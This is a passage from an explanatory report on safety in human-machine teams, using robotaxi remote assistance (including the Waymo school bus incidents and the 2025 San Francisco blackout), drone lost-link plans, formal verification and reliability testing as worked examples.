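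The reason the agent answered "No" is still unknown. The NTSB's account, released on March 3, is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation has since expanded to include an incident on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

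Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor old information from a slow connection seems likely to be the main explanation for the agent's mistake, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about both. The Waymo staff who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. The bus had also been standing long enough for several cars to pass it, so a normal delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden the stop arms. A frozen or unclear picture remains possible, as does carelessness.

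The wording of the question could also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent who answers "No" might mean that the vehicle is another kind of bus or that the lights are off, and the car cannot distinguish these answers.

Markey's office also asks why the car followed the advice, since all seven companies claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. This is probably because a car can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with its own sensor data and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. But the Austin car asked a factual question because its own perception had not resolved it, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

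Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. Waymo replies that its software always stays in charge. Both can be true, but Koopman's point matters more for safety, because a car that acts on false information can endanger a child even if it carries out every manoeuvre perfectly.

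### Better displays

Showing people better information is the cheapest remedy and needs no extra staff. Patriot's display could have emphasised that the "missile" was descending towards a friendly airfield. The robotaxi's screen could show separate questions about the bus and its signals, and warn the agent that the car will drive past if the answer is "No".

However, a display cannot show what no sensor has measured, and people who lack the time to understand extra information may ignore it or accept it blindly. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also strengthen automation bias. Designers should therefore test a new display by deliberately introducing machine errors and measuring both c and e, since users may like a display that makes their decisions worse.

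Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations operators accept. If a machine errs 1% of the time, an operator who catches 70% of errors has only about a 3% chance of accepting 500 recommendations in a row. An operator who does so is probably not checking them. A supervisor can spot such a run in the log without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

### A second check on high-severity answers

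A second person could check any answer that might lead to serious harm. Suppose the Austin car thought there was a 60% chance that the bus was loading children, and that remote agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", the chance is still 3%. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait until the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 1 in 1,600.

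Requiring second opinions would add little work. Only an answer that releases the car needs one, because a wrong "Yes" merely keeps the car waiting. If 2% of answers need a second opinion, the workload rises by about 2%. Waymo's existing checks on its agents include sampled reviews, monthly coaching and immediate decertification after a mistake. These may improve future answers, but they come too late to help a car that has already received a wrong one.

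The main objection is that two people looking at the same bad picture are not independent. If half of an agent's mistakes come from pictures that would mislead anyone, two "No" answers leave a 1.5% chance that the bus is loading, which is far above the threshold. The second agent should at least not see the first one's answer, and should ideally get a different camera view. A second check is also of no use when time is short. The Patriot crew had a minute, and there is much less time to avoid a car collision.

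### Machines that can refuse

A machine that can reject instructions protects against human error at the moment it occurs. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars reject unsafe paths. In one of its examples, a car delayed a manoeuvre suggested by a human agent because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The car's sensors detected the cyclist at that moment, while the agent's view was slightly out of date.

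The machine, rather than the person, may be wrong, as MCAS was on the two 737 MAX jets that crashed. Giving every machine general authority to overrule people would create more cases like this.

A one-sided rule avoids most of the problem. The machine may refuse an instruction to do something more dangerous, such as driving on or firing, but must obey an instruction to stop or hold fire. Under this rule, the Austin car could have kept waiting because of the flashing lights and extended stop arms, even after the agent answered "No". The car would need to detect the stop arms well enough to doubt the agent, and it would sometimes block traffic by waiting behind a parked bus.

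Refusing to move can be the riskier choice, though. A car stopped on a railway crossing may be in more danger if it rejects an instruction to drive off than if it obeys. The rule therefore has to depend on where the vehicle is.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school, but Talk1370 reports that the company refused. With a suspension, no agent would have had to judge whether a school bus was loading, though the service would have been less useful for a few hours a day.

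## Graceful degradation and fallback states

Graceful degradation means planning for a system to lose its functions one step at a time. Before the remote agent answered, the Waymo car in Austin had stopped driving through the scene by itself, but it still held its position, tracked the traffic around it and kept its link to the company.

### A ladder for one robotaxi

Designers can arrange the steps as a ladder. Here is an invented one for a robotaxi:

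| Step | Trigger | Remaining ability | Who stabilises | Who diagnoses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | No faults, conditions inside the design limits | Normal trips | Car | Car | Car |
| Reduced speed or area | Heavy rain or a dirty sensor | Slower trips, no freeways | Car | Car and fleet staff | Car sets speed, staff set area |
| Human help | A scene the software cannot resolve | Holding position or creeping forward | Car | Remote agent | Agent advises, car acts |
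| Minimal risk condition | No answer within 60 seconds, or a serious fault | Pulling over, hazard lights, unlocking doors | Car, using its backup controller | Fleet staff | Car decides to stop, staff decide what follows |
| Recovery | The car is parked and staff know the cause | Driving to the depot, or a tow | Field crew | Engineers | A named person authorises the restart |

The table separates stabilising, diagnosing and deciding because they take different amounts of time. Keeping a car in its lane after a tyre bursts requires a response within fractions of a second, so only the car can do it. Finding out why the tyre burst might take a person with a torch an hour. The car would also go straight to the minimal risk condition, because a remote agent's advice would not help.

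The driving-automation standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi has to reach this state without a person's help, so each fallback step should need less equipment than the one above it. Human help requires a data link and an available agent. If the car also needed an agent's permission to pull over, it could neither get help nor pull over when the phone network failed. Without the 60-second limit on waiting for an agent, a car that gets no answer could stay in the middle of a junction indefinitely.

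It should be harder for a system to return towards normal operation than to enter a fallback state. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* gives the example of a robot that enters a safe mode after a failure and alerts a person, who must authorise the restart. Software that failed to detect its own fault cannot be relied on to determine whether the fault has gone.

In practice, people nearby often have to handle the recovery. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes how firefighters deal with a driverless car in their way. They try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker or microphone. If remote staff can't reposition the car, the company can release control so that a firefighter can move it, which takes that firefighter away from the fire.

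A regulator can also restrict a fleet to more limited operation. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that such incursions had continued despite corrective actions. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. This is a much smaller loss of service than a full suspension, though it moves some trips onto streets with more pedestrians and cyclists.

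### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a safe state in which it stops performing its function. The redesigned MCAS, for example, switches off when its sensors disagree. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault, at least for long enough to reach safety. Designers choose between them based on whether losing the function is dangerous. An airliner can fly without MCAS, but a fly-by-wire airliner carries several flight computers because it cannot fly without them.

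A robotaxi's trip can be fail-safe, because passengers can usually find another ride, but its steering and braking should be fail-operational, because the car needs them to get out of traffic.

Calculations that assume independent failures overstate the benefit of backup equipment when one fault can disable both the primary and the backup. If a car has two brake controllers that each fail once every 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both during a one-hour trip is 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of failures disable both controllers, perhaps through a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. Adding a third controller on the same supply would barely reduce that risk.

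### When stopping is not safe

A stopped car is unlikely to run anybody over, but it can still hurt people by being in the way. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waiting may not be a stable fallback state. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A waiting car should pull over while it still has some charge, because it cannot move to a better position once its battery is flat.

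The best place to stop depends on the fault. A car that only has trouble interpreting a situation can drive another 200 metres to a parking space, but one with failing brakes should probably stop in its lane, even though other drivers will have to go around it.

### Lost links in the air

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so an uncrewed one needs a plan for what to do when its control link fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the aircraft to follow a predictable, preprogrammed manoeuvre. The FAA's standard conditions for flights by public agencies have required lost-link routes to avoid unexpected turn-backs and altitude changes, and to leave time to coordinate with air traffic control. The aircraft can also transmit the transponder code 7400, which lets controllers know that its pilot has lost the link. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of its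 way, since they can't give it instructions.

An aircraft that loses its control link is typically programmed to circle at a set point in case the link returns, then fly home and land. Fuel limits how long it can circle. An aircraft with 60 minutes of fuel that needs 25 minutes to get home and 10 in reserve can circle for at most 25 minutes.

A fallback plan can itself fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link to its operators over Maryland and flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from returning as programmed.

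In a war, flying home after losing contact can be a bad fallback even when the aircraft does it correctly. If an enemy jams two drones in different places and both head straight for their base, anyone tracking them on radar can find the base by extending the two paths until they cross. Returning also abandons the team. If four uncrewed jets are protecting a crewed fighter and all four leave when they lose contact, an enemy can remove the pilot's escort by jamming their radio links.

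Planners can instead send a jammed drone to a holding point away from the base, or let it stay in formation using its own sensors. Both options have risks. An enemy may discover the holding point, and a pilot can't call off a jammed drone. A predictable route keeps a civil drone safe around other traffic but makes a military drone easier to ambush. The commander therefore has to choose a lost-link plan for each part of the mission, and the drone has to store those plans on board.

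A drone that loses its communications link should not gain authority over weapons. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from engaging targets of their own choosing when communications fail. Under such a rule, a jammed drone would lose one function but could still fly in formation and gather information.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

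In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

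Sometimes, however, a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, hundreds of cars were driving among dark traffic signals. The requests piled up, and some cars waited at junctions until an agent answered. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

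This timeline combines the city's filing with the answers that Waymo (2026) gave to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of robotaxi services:

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
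| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send crews to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
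| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The company's other safeguards also failed during the second fire. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city sent driverless-car companies messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:43 to get the car moved and was still on hold at 5:53. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to this hotline. The calls averaged five minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

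At a conference with the regulator on January 9, Waymo acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed then that its figures on stoppages were confidential, but three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

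The roughly 1,600 stops averaged about two per car, though some accounts, including those by KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, treat them as 1,600 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. Stops at that rate would have been a nuisance from a single car, but they helped to jam the city because there were 829 cars.

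It is hard to say how much harm the cars did. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42. Emergency workers documented moving stuck cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two. The city believes its records miss many cases because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the blackout caused much of the disruption.

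Waymo called the event a novel challenge. SFMTA responded on the city's behalf that widespread power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen, and that regulators should require companies to plan for them. The city has the better case because power cuts are common, Waymo already had a procedure for dark signals, and the hotline had failed before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

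The regulator's questions have led to few official findings about the blackout so far. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), which one of the regulator's commissioners proposed in September, lists nine findings of fact about robotaxi services, none of which concerns the blackout. The public account therefore rests mainly on evidence from the company and the city, which both have an interest in how people interpret it.

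### How a queue stops a fleet

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute, and the agents are idle three-quarters of the time. In a blackout, the fleet sends 80 a minute. The queue then grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes 400 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait ten minutes for an answer.

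This assumes that waiting cars do not reduce demand. In reality, a car standing at a junction doesn't reach the next dark signal, so it sends no new request. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each sends a request every ten minutes while it is moving. If Q cars are waiting, the queue grows each minute by:

(800 − Q)/10 − 40

After t minutes, the number of waiting cars is:

Q = 400 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

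This gives 253 waiting cars after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour. The queue levels off at 400 because, with half the fleet blocking the road, the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the agents can answer.

If the fleet doubles to 1,600 cars but the number of agents stays at 20, the queue levels off at 1,200 stuck cars, three times as many as before. This supports San Francisco's argument that emergency plans should scale with the size of a company's fleet.

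The staffing seems ample in normal conditions but not in the blackout. On an ordinary day, if cars needed help independently of each other, more than 20 would need an agent at once less than one ten-millionth of the time. The company could wrongly conclude that the fallback works after testing one car at a dark signal on 800 different days and getting an answer within 30 seconds every time. Those results would be accurate, but they would not show what happens when 800 cars are at dark signals on the same evening.

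Companies therefore have to test their fallback with the whole fleet failing at once. They could send simulated requests to their real remote assistance centre at the rate expected in a blackout, and measure how long each car waits and what it would be blocking. During the test, they should also cut off services that the same emergency could disable, such as phone service or power at the depot, and call the emergency hotline to check whether anyone answers.

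### Remedies and the risks they add

The same example gives a rough comparison of the main remedies, using the simpler version in which waiting cars do not reduce demand:

| Remedy | Longest queue | When it clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 after ten minutes, and growing | Not during the blackout |
| Cars request confirmation a quarter as often | Close to zero | No lasting queue |
| 40 extra agents from the start | Close to zero | No lasting queue |
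| 40 extra agents after ten minutes | 400 | After 20 minutes |
| All moving cars park after two minutes | 80 | After 4 minutes |

**Local authority to proceed.** Letting cars cross dark traffic signals without confirmation removes the cause of the queue and has almost no downside. Waymo has moved in this direction. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests for confirmation.

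Dropping the confirmations adds risk because they presumably prevented some mistakes. If they prevented one dangerous crossing in every 2,000, dropping them for 7,000 crossings would add three or four. Dark junctions are also unusually confusing. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of them on the night of the blackout, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. A wrong setting for a whole region would also make every car there proceed with too little caution at the same time. The authority to cross without confirmation should therefore cover only junctions that the car can see clearly, and it should end when the car detects a person directing traffic.

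**Spare staff.** Extra agents preserve the human check, although a wrong human answer can still send a car into danger. With 60 agents in the example, each would be busy 67% of the time in a blackout but only 8% on an ordinary day. That is a lot of idle staff, given that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for its entire fleet. Companies could keep the extra agents on call or give them other work, but people who rarely answer requests may be slow or make mistakes when requests come. The extra agents also have to start early. If they start after ten minutes, 400 cars are already waiting, and clearing them takes another ten minutes.

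Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had systems for adding remote agents when demand rises, but KQED reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many people it had added to handle surges. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the same backlog would form again.

**Early withdrawal.** Taking cars off the road before the queue of requests grows protects emergency routes even if the cars and agents do not improve. In December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests about dark signals had surged. The Voice of San Francisco attributes the delay to Waymo's procedure of completing trips instead of cancelling them and to the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for such surges, which is a better trigger because it depends on the fleet's own condition rather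 than the utility's forecast.

Withdrawing cars have to park nearby, at least at first, because driving to a distant depot takes them through more dark signals, and they may send a request at each one. If the whole fleet does this at once, it lengthens the queue of requests. The depot may also have no power when the cars arrive. Waymo sensibly told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves, but it started late. Even a good withdrawal leaves some passengers on dark streets short of their destinations, and a false alarm would do this needlessly.

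Since April 2026, California has had rules to help emergency services deal with this problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone. But a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave a zone on command, and moving hundreds of cars at once could create a new jam just outside it.

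Two storms in November 2026 tested early withdrawal. On November 18, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service as heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause at around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Two stuck cars are far better than the hundreds stuck in the blackout, but the comparison is loose because floods and blackouts are different problems.

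Before the next storm, Waymo paused its entire service. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause on Sunday, November 22, and planned to begin it at 4 a.m. the next day, while the mayor was still advising residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. Parking the cars in advance keeps them from getting stuck in flooded streets, but it left people without the service on a day when many of them needed to travel. The method also depends on a forecast, so it can't be used for unpredicted events such as a substation fire.

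## Analysis, proof and testing before use

Waymo learned during a blackout that its remote staff could not answer hundreds of cars at once, although it could have predicted this with a simple queue calculation. Engineers try to find such problems before anyone uses the system. They usually start with the cheapest methods, which need only a description of the design, and finish with tests that involve people and real vehicles.

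### Hazard analysis of the whole team

People can get hurt in a team even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that break, but Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method, deals with these interactions. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, analysts draw the system as controllers and feedback loops. They then consider how each command could be unsafe: a controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.

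Engineers also use lists of guidewords to prompt their imagination. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, give one such list for software. Here it is applied to a remote agent's answer when a robotaxi asks about a school bus:

| Guideword | Problem with the answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It never arrives | The car blocks the road |
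| Commission | It arrives although this car asked nothing | An answer meant for another car sends this one past the bus |
| Early | The agent replies before the bus driver extends the stop arms | The car acts on a "No" that is no longer true |
| Late | It arrives after a long delay | The car blocks an ambulance |
| Value | It is wrong | The car passes children who are boarding, as in Austin |

This takes a few minutes and covers both the Austin incident and much of the San Francisco blackout. It does not show how likely each problem is, or that a blackout would delay answers to hundreds of cars at the same time.

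Larwood and colleagues propose a method specifically for teams in which the person and the machine each run their own decision loop. It has five steps:

1. Draw the task as a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine. Each of them repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts.
2. Mark every point where information crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each crossing.
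4. Restate each failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace it backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects.

The general list covers both the machine and the person using it. Analysts consider whether the machine's output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a tiny change in input can cause a large change in output. They also consider how the machine handles uncertainty and how it performs at the edge of its operational design domain. Finally, they consider whether a person might use the output in a way the designer did not intend, or stop using it.

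Larwood and colleagues apply this to their imaginary air traffic controller, who receives recommended landing sequences from software when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. To illustrate with invented numbers how the speeds of the two loops matter, suppose the software updates its recommendation every 5 seconds, the controller needs 20 seconds to assess one, and each update has a 30% chance of changing the sequence. The chance that the sequence survives four updates is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so about three times in four the controller finishes assessing a sequence that the software has already replaced.

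Tracing this backwards might reveal that two sequences are almost equally good, so slight changes in the wind keep reversing their ranking. Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis as one remedy, which here means changing the recommendation only when the new sequence is better by a clear margin. If this cuts the chance of a change to 2% per update, the sequence stays the same for the full 20 seconds 92% of the time. The margin should not apply to an aircraft that is running out of fuel.

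The method is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Larwood and colleagues have tried it only on this invented example, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step. They intend it to supplement established methods. A useful test would be to give two groups of analysts the designs of systems with known accident records, with one group using this method and the other using STPA, and compare how many of the real causes each group finds.

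### Proving properties of a pilot and a software copilot

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a model of a system has some property in every situation the model allows, whereas testing covers only the situations that somebody tries. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies formal verification to a human pilot and a software copilot flying a small passenger aircraft over a city. Two NASA researchers advised on the scenarios and the verification.

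The aircraft estimates its position from GPS, laser measurements and motion sensors. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot detects that GPS disagrees with the other two sources and warns the pilot that it is unreliable, and the pilot can accept or reject the warning. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot calls off the landing, and the copilot suggests other places to land. The pilot always makes the final decision.

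The researchers described each team member's duties as a precise contract. The pilot must answer "agree" or "disagree" one time step after the copilot reports an unreliable sensor. The copilot must keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable one is available. A program then proved that if both members keep their contracts, the team has nine properties. These are some of them:

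- If the pilot agrees with the warning and the copilot has recommended another sensor, the aircraft switches to that sensor.
- If the pilot disagrees, the aircraft keeps using the current sensor.
- The aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the fault has only just appeared, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

The researchers still had to show that the copilot's actual code satisfies its contract. They wrote a translator that converts the code into input for a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviour for violations of a property. They ran 24 queries for the GPS scenario and 26 for the blocked landing pad.

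The whole process, including simulation, exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translator, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumed behaviour of the pilot. For instance, the copilot had rules for throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not for exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. A tester could fly many simulated trips without hitting exactly that value. The copilot also failed to check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it.

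The tools can also give wrong results. When the translator gave one variable the wrong type, the model checker accepted every property it should have rejected. Engineers can guard against this by including statements they know to be false and making sure the checker rejects them.

The proof is weakest where it involves the pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that requirements cannot be imposed on a human as they can on software, and they left the case of a late or silent pilot to future work. Under the copilot's contract, silence has the same effect as disagreement, so the aircraft keeps using the faulty sensor. Even with a valid proof, if GPS fails once every 100 hours and the pilot misses one warning in 50, then once every 5,000 hours the aircraft will continue on a position that the copilot has flagged as suspect.

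If the pilot answers promptly but wrongly insists that GPS is fine, the aircraft keeps using it, as the proved property requires. The property guarantees that the copilot obeys the pilot, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft is safe.

Designers can turn some assumptions about people into properties of the software. The display might enable the button for calling off a landing only during landing, so the pilot cannot press it at the wrong time. Software cannot make the pilot answer a warning, but the copilot could switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within ten seconds. A model checker could then verify what happens when the pilot does nothing.

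The model also contains assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other sensor, so if two sensors drift together, it can accept them and reject a correct one. When the researchers removed their assumptions about how the aircraft behaves, the model checker produced two counterexamples. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which is unrealistic. In the other, the sensors failed and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault, which is plausible when an aircraft flies between tall buildings.

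The contract also referred to a "recommended sensor", which had no equivalent in the code, so the researchers checked the closest property they could express. This is probably good enough for a research prototype, but it leaves the argument from the code to the team's nine properties incomplete.

### Simulation and fault injection

Simulation can reveal problems with timing and physics that the logical model leaves out. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues connected their copilot to a flight simulator, its commands took a while to have an effect, and the copilot repeated them instead of waiting. The researchers fixed this by having it store each command until the command took effect.

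A simulator models only the effects its programmers include. The path-following robot described earlier strayed more than three times as far on a real floor as in a detailed simulation with the same settings. Models of human behaviour are probably even less realistic than models of wheels, since nobody has equations for how a tired pilot reacts to an unexpected warning.

Running more simulations does not necessarily test more kinds of situation. Suppose weather, road layout and pedestrian behaviour each have 20 equally likely types, and a fault appears only with one combination of the three. There are 8,000 combinations, so 10,000 random simulations still have a 29% chance of missing the fault. Testing every combination once takes fewer runs and is sure to include it.

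Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues, in their agenda for making embodied AI reliable, favour measuring test coverage by objects, movements and environmental conditions. An older measure counts how many of a neural network's units a set of tests activates, but this number correlates only weakly with finding defects. They also warn that language models, which can write test scenarios easily, may produce physically impossible ones.

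Fault injection means causing faults deliberately, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did when they added errors to the GPS reading. It is the quickest way to estimate how well a system detects faults and recovers from them. If GPS fails naturally once every 10,000 hours, engineers would need about a million hours to observe 100 failures, but they could inject 100 in a day.

The success rate from a fault-injection test applies only to the kinds of fault injected. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of injected faults, but one real fault in five is of a kind that nobody thought to inject, and the monitor catches only half of those. It then catches about 89% of real faults and misses about 11%, compared with 1% in the test.

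### Tests with operators and real vehicles

Simulator tests with real operators can show that they misread a display, overlook a warning or take too long to respond. Such tests would be a good way to check the assumption that a pilot always answers the copilot. But they can fail, as Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did, by leaving out the other alarms that real crews would face.

Even in a realistic test, people tend to be more alert than they would be at work, because they know researchers are watching and something usually happens every few minutes. A remote operator who has seen no serious problem for three months may react differently. To measure this, researchers could hide occasional simulated faults in ordinary shifts, provided that a wrong response could not affect a real vehicle.

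The number of participants also matters. A study with 26 drivers, like the takeover experiment described earlier, has only a 23% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1% of drivers. It can estimate the typical takeover time fairly well, but a designer who needs a limit that 99% of drivers can meet has to test hundreds of people.

Flight tests expose errors in the model itself. Analyzing the equations behind Guardrails, for example, would not have revealed the small load overshoots that appeared in flight. But flights are expensive, so there are few of them. Test teams also avoid the most dangerous conditions, so evidence is scarcest for the situations where a safeguard matters most.

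### What developers did in practice

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that gives some idea of how developers use these methods outside research papers. Most respondents worked on space, aviation or military systems. They answered between April and June 2019, and only 12% of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, so the results may not represent current practice.

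On the questions about runtime monitoring and error handling, 34 people responded:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How did you monitor the system while it operated? | Checking that variables stayed in range (29%), monitoring requirements (21%), checking that commands had the intended effect (16%) |
| What happened after an error? | Notifying the operator (30%), handing control to the operator (20%), autonomous action (16%), adapting the mission (14%), treating it like a system failure (14%), taking control from the operator (3%) |

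Respondents could choose several answers, but the percentages for error handling add up to about 100, so they are probably shares of all the answers rather than of the 34 respondents.

Range checks are cheap, but they miss wrong values that look plausible, such as a pedestrian detector's report of an empty road.

Half of the answers about error handling involved notifying a person or giving that person control. This matches the traditional approach in aviation. In a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain that existing safety arguments rely on transferring authority from an automated function to a human when something goes wrong. They argue that this won't be enough as automation takes over the crew's duties, because the automation will have to handle more of the hazards itself. The person's understanding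 of the aircraft's state may also differ from the machine's estimate at the handover.

Developers seem to have tested their systems' ordinary function more often than their safety. Of the 36 people who answered a separate question, 83% had checked performance, 78% correctness, 56% safety and 11% security. Automated analysis of models accounted for 3% of the methods developers used to check autonomous components, so the kind of proof that Bhattacharyya and colleagues attempted was rare.

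### How much failure-free testing is enough

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such successes, for example, the bound is about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

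Singletary and colleagues report 14 successful test points for Guardrails. If these had been independent trials, the exact formula would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 19% on the probability of failure. They were not really independent, because they all involved one aircraft over two weeks.

For a system that runs continuously, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. The table shows how long engineers would have to test to support different failure rates:

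| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running nonstop | 1,000 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| More than 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| More than 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row shows the standard for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have to restart the test, because the earlier hours tested a different program.

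In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid starting again by extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second, because testers would almost never encounter the bugs that remained.

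Simulation can cover many hours of driving quickly, but it bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. Ten thousand computers, each simulating driving at 100 times real speed, cover 3 billion hours in about four months. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the car's cameras once every 10,000 hours, the simulated fleet will never encounter it.

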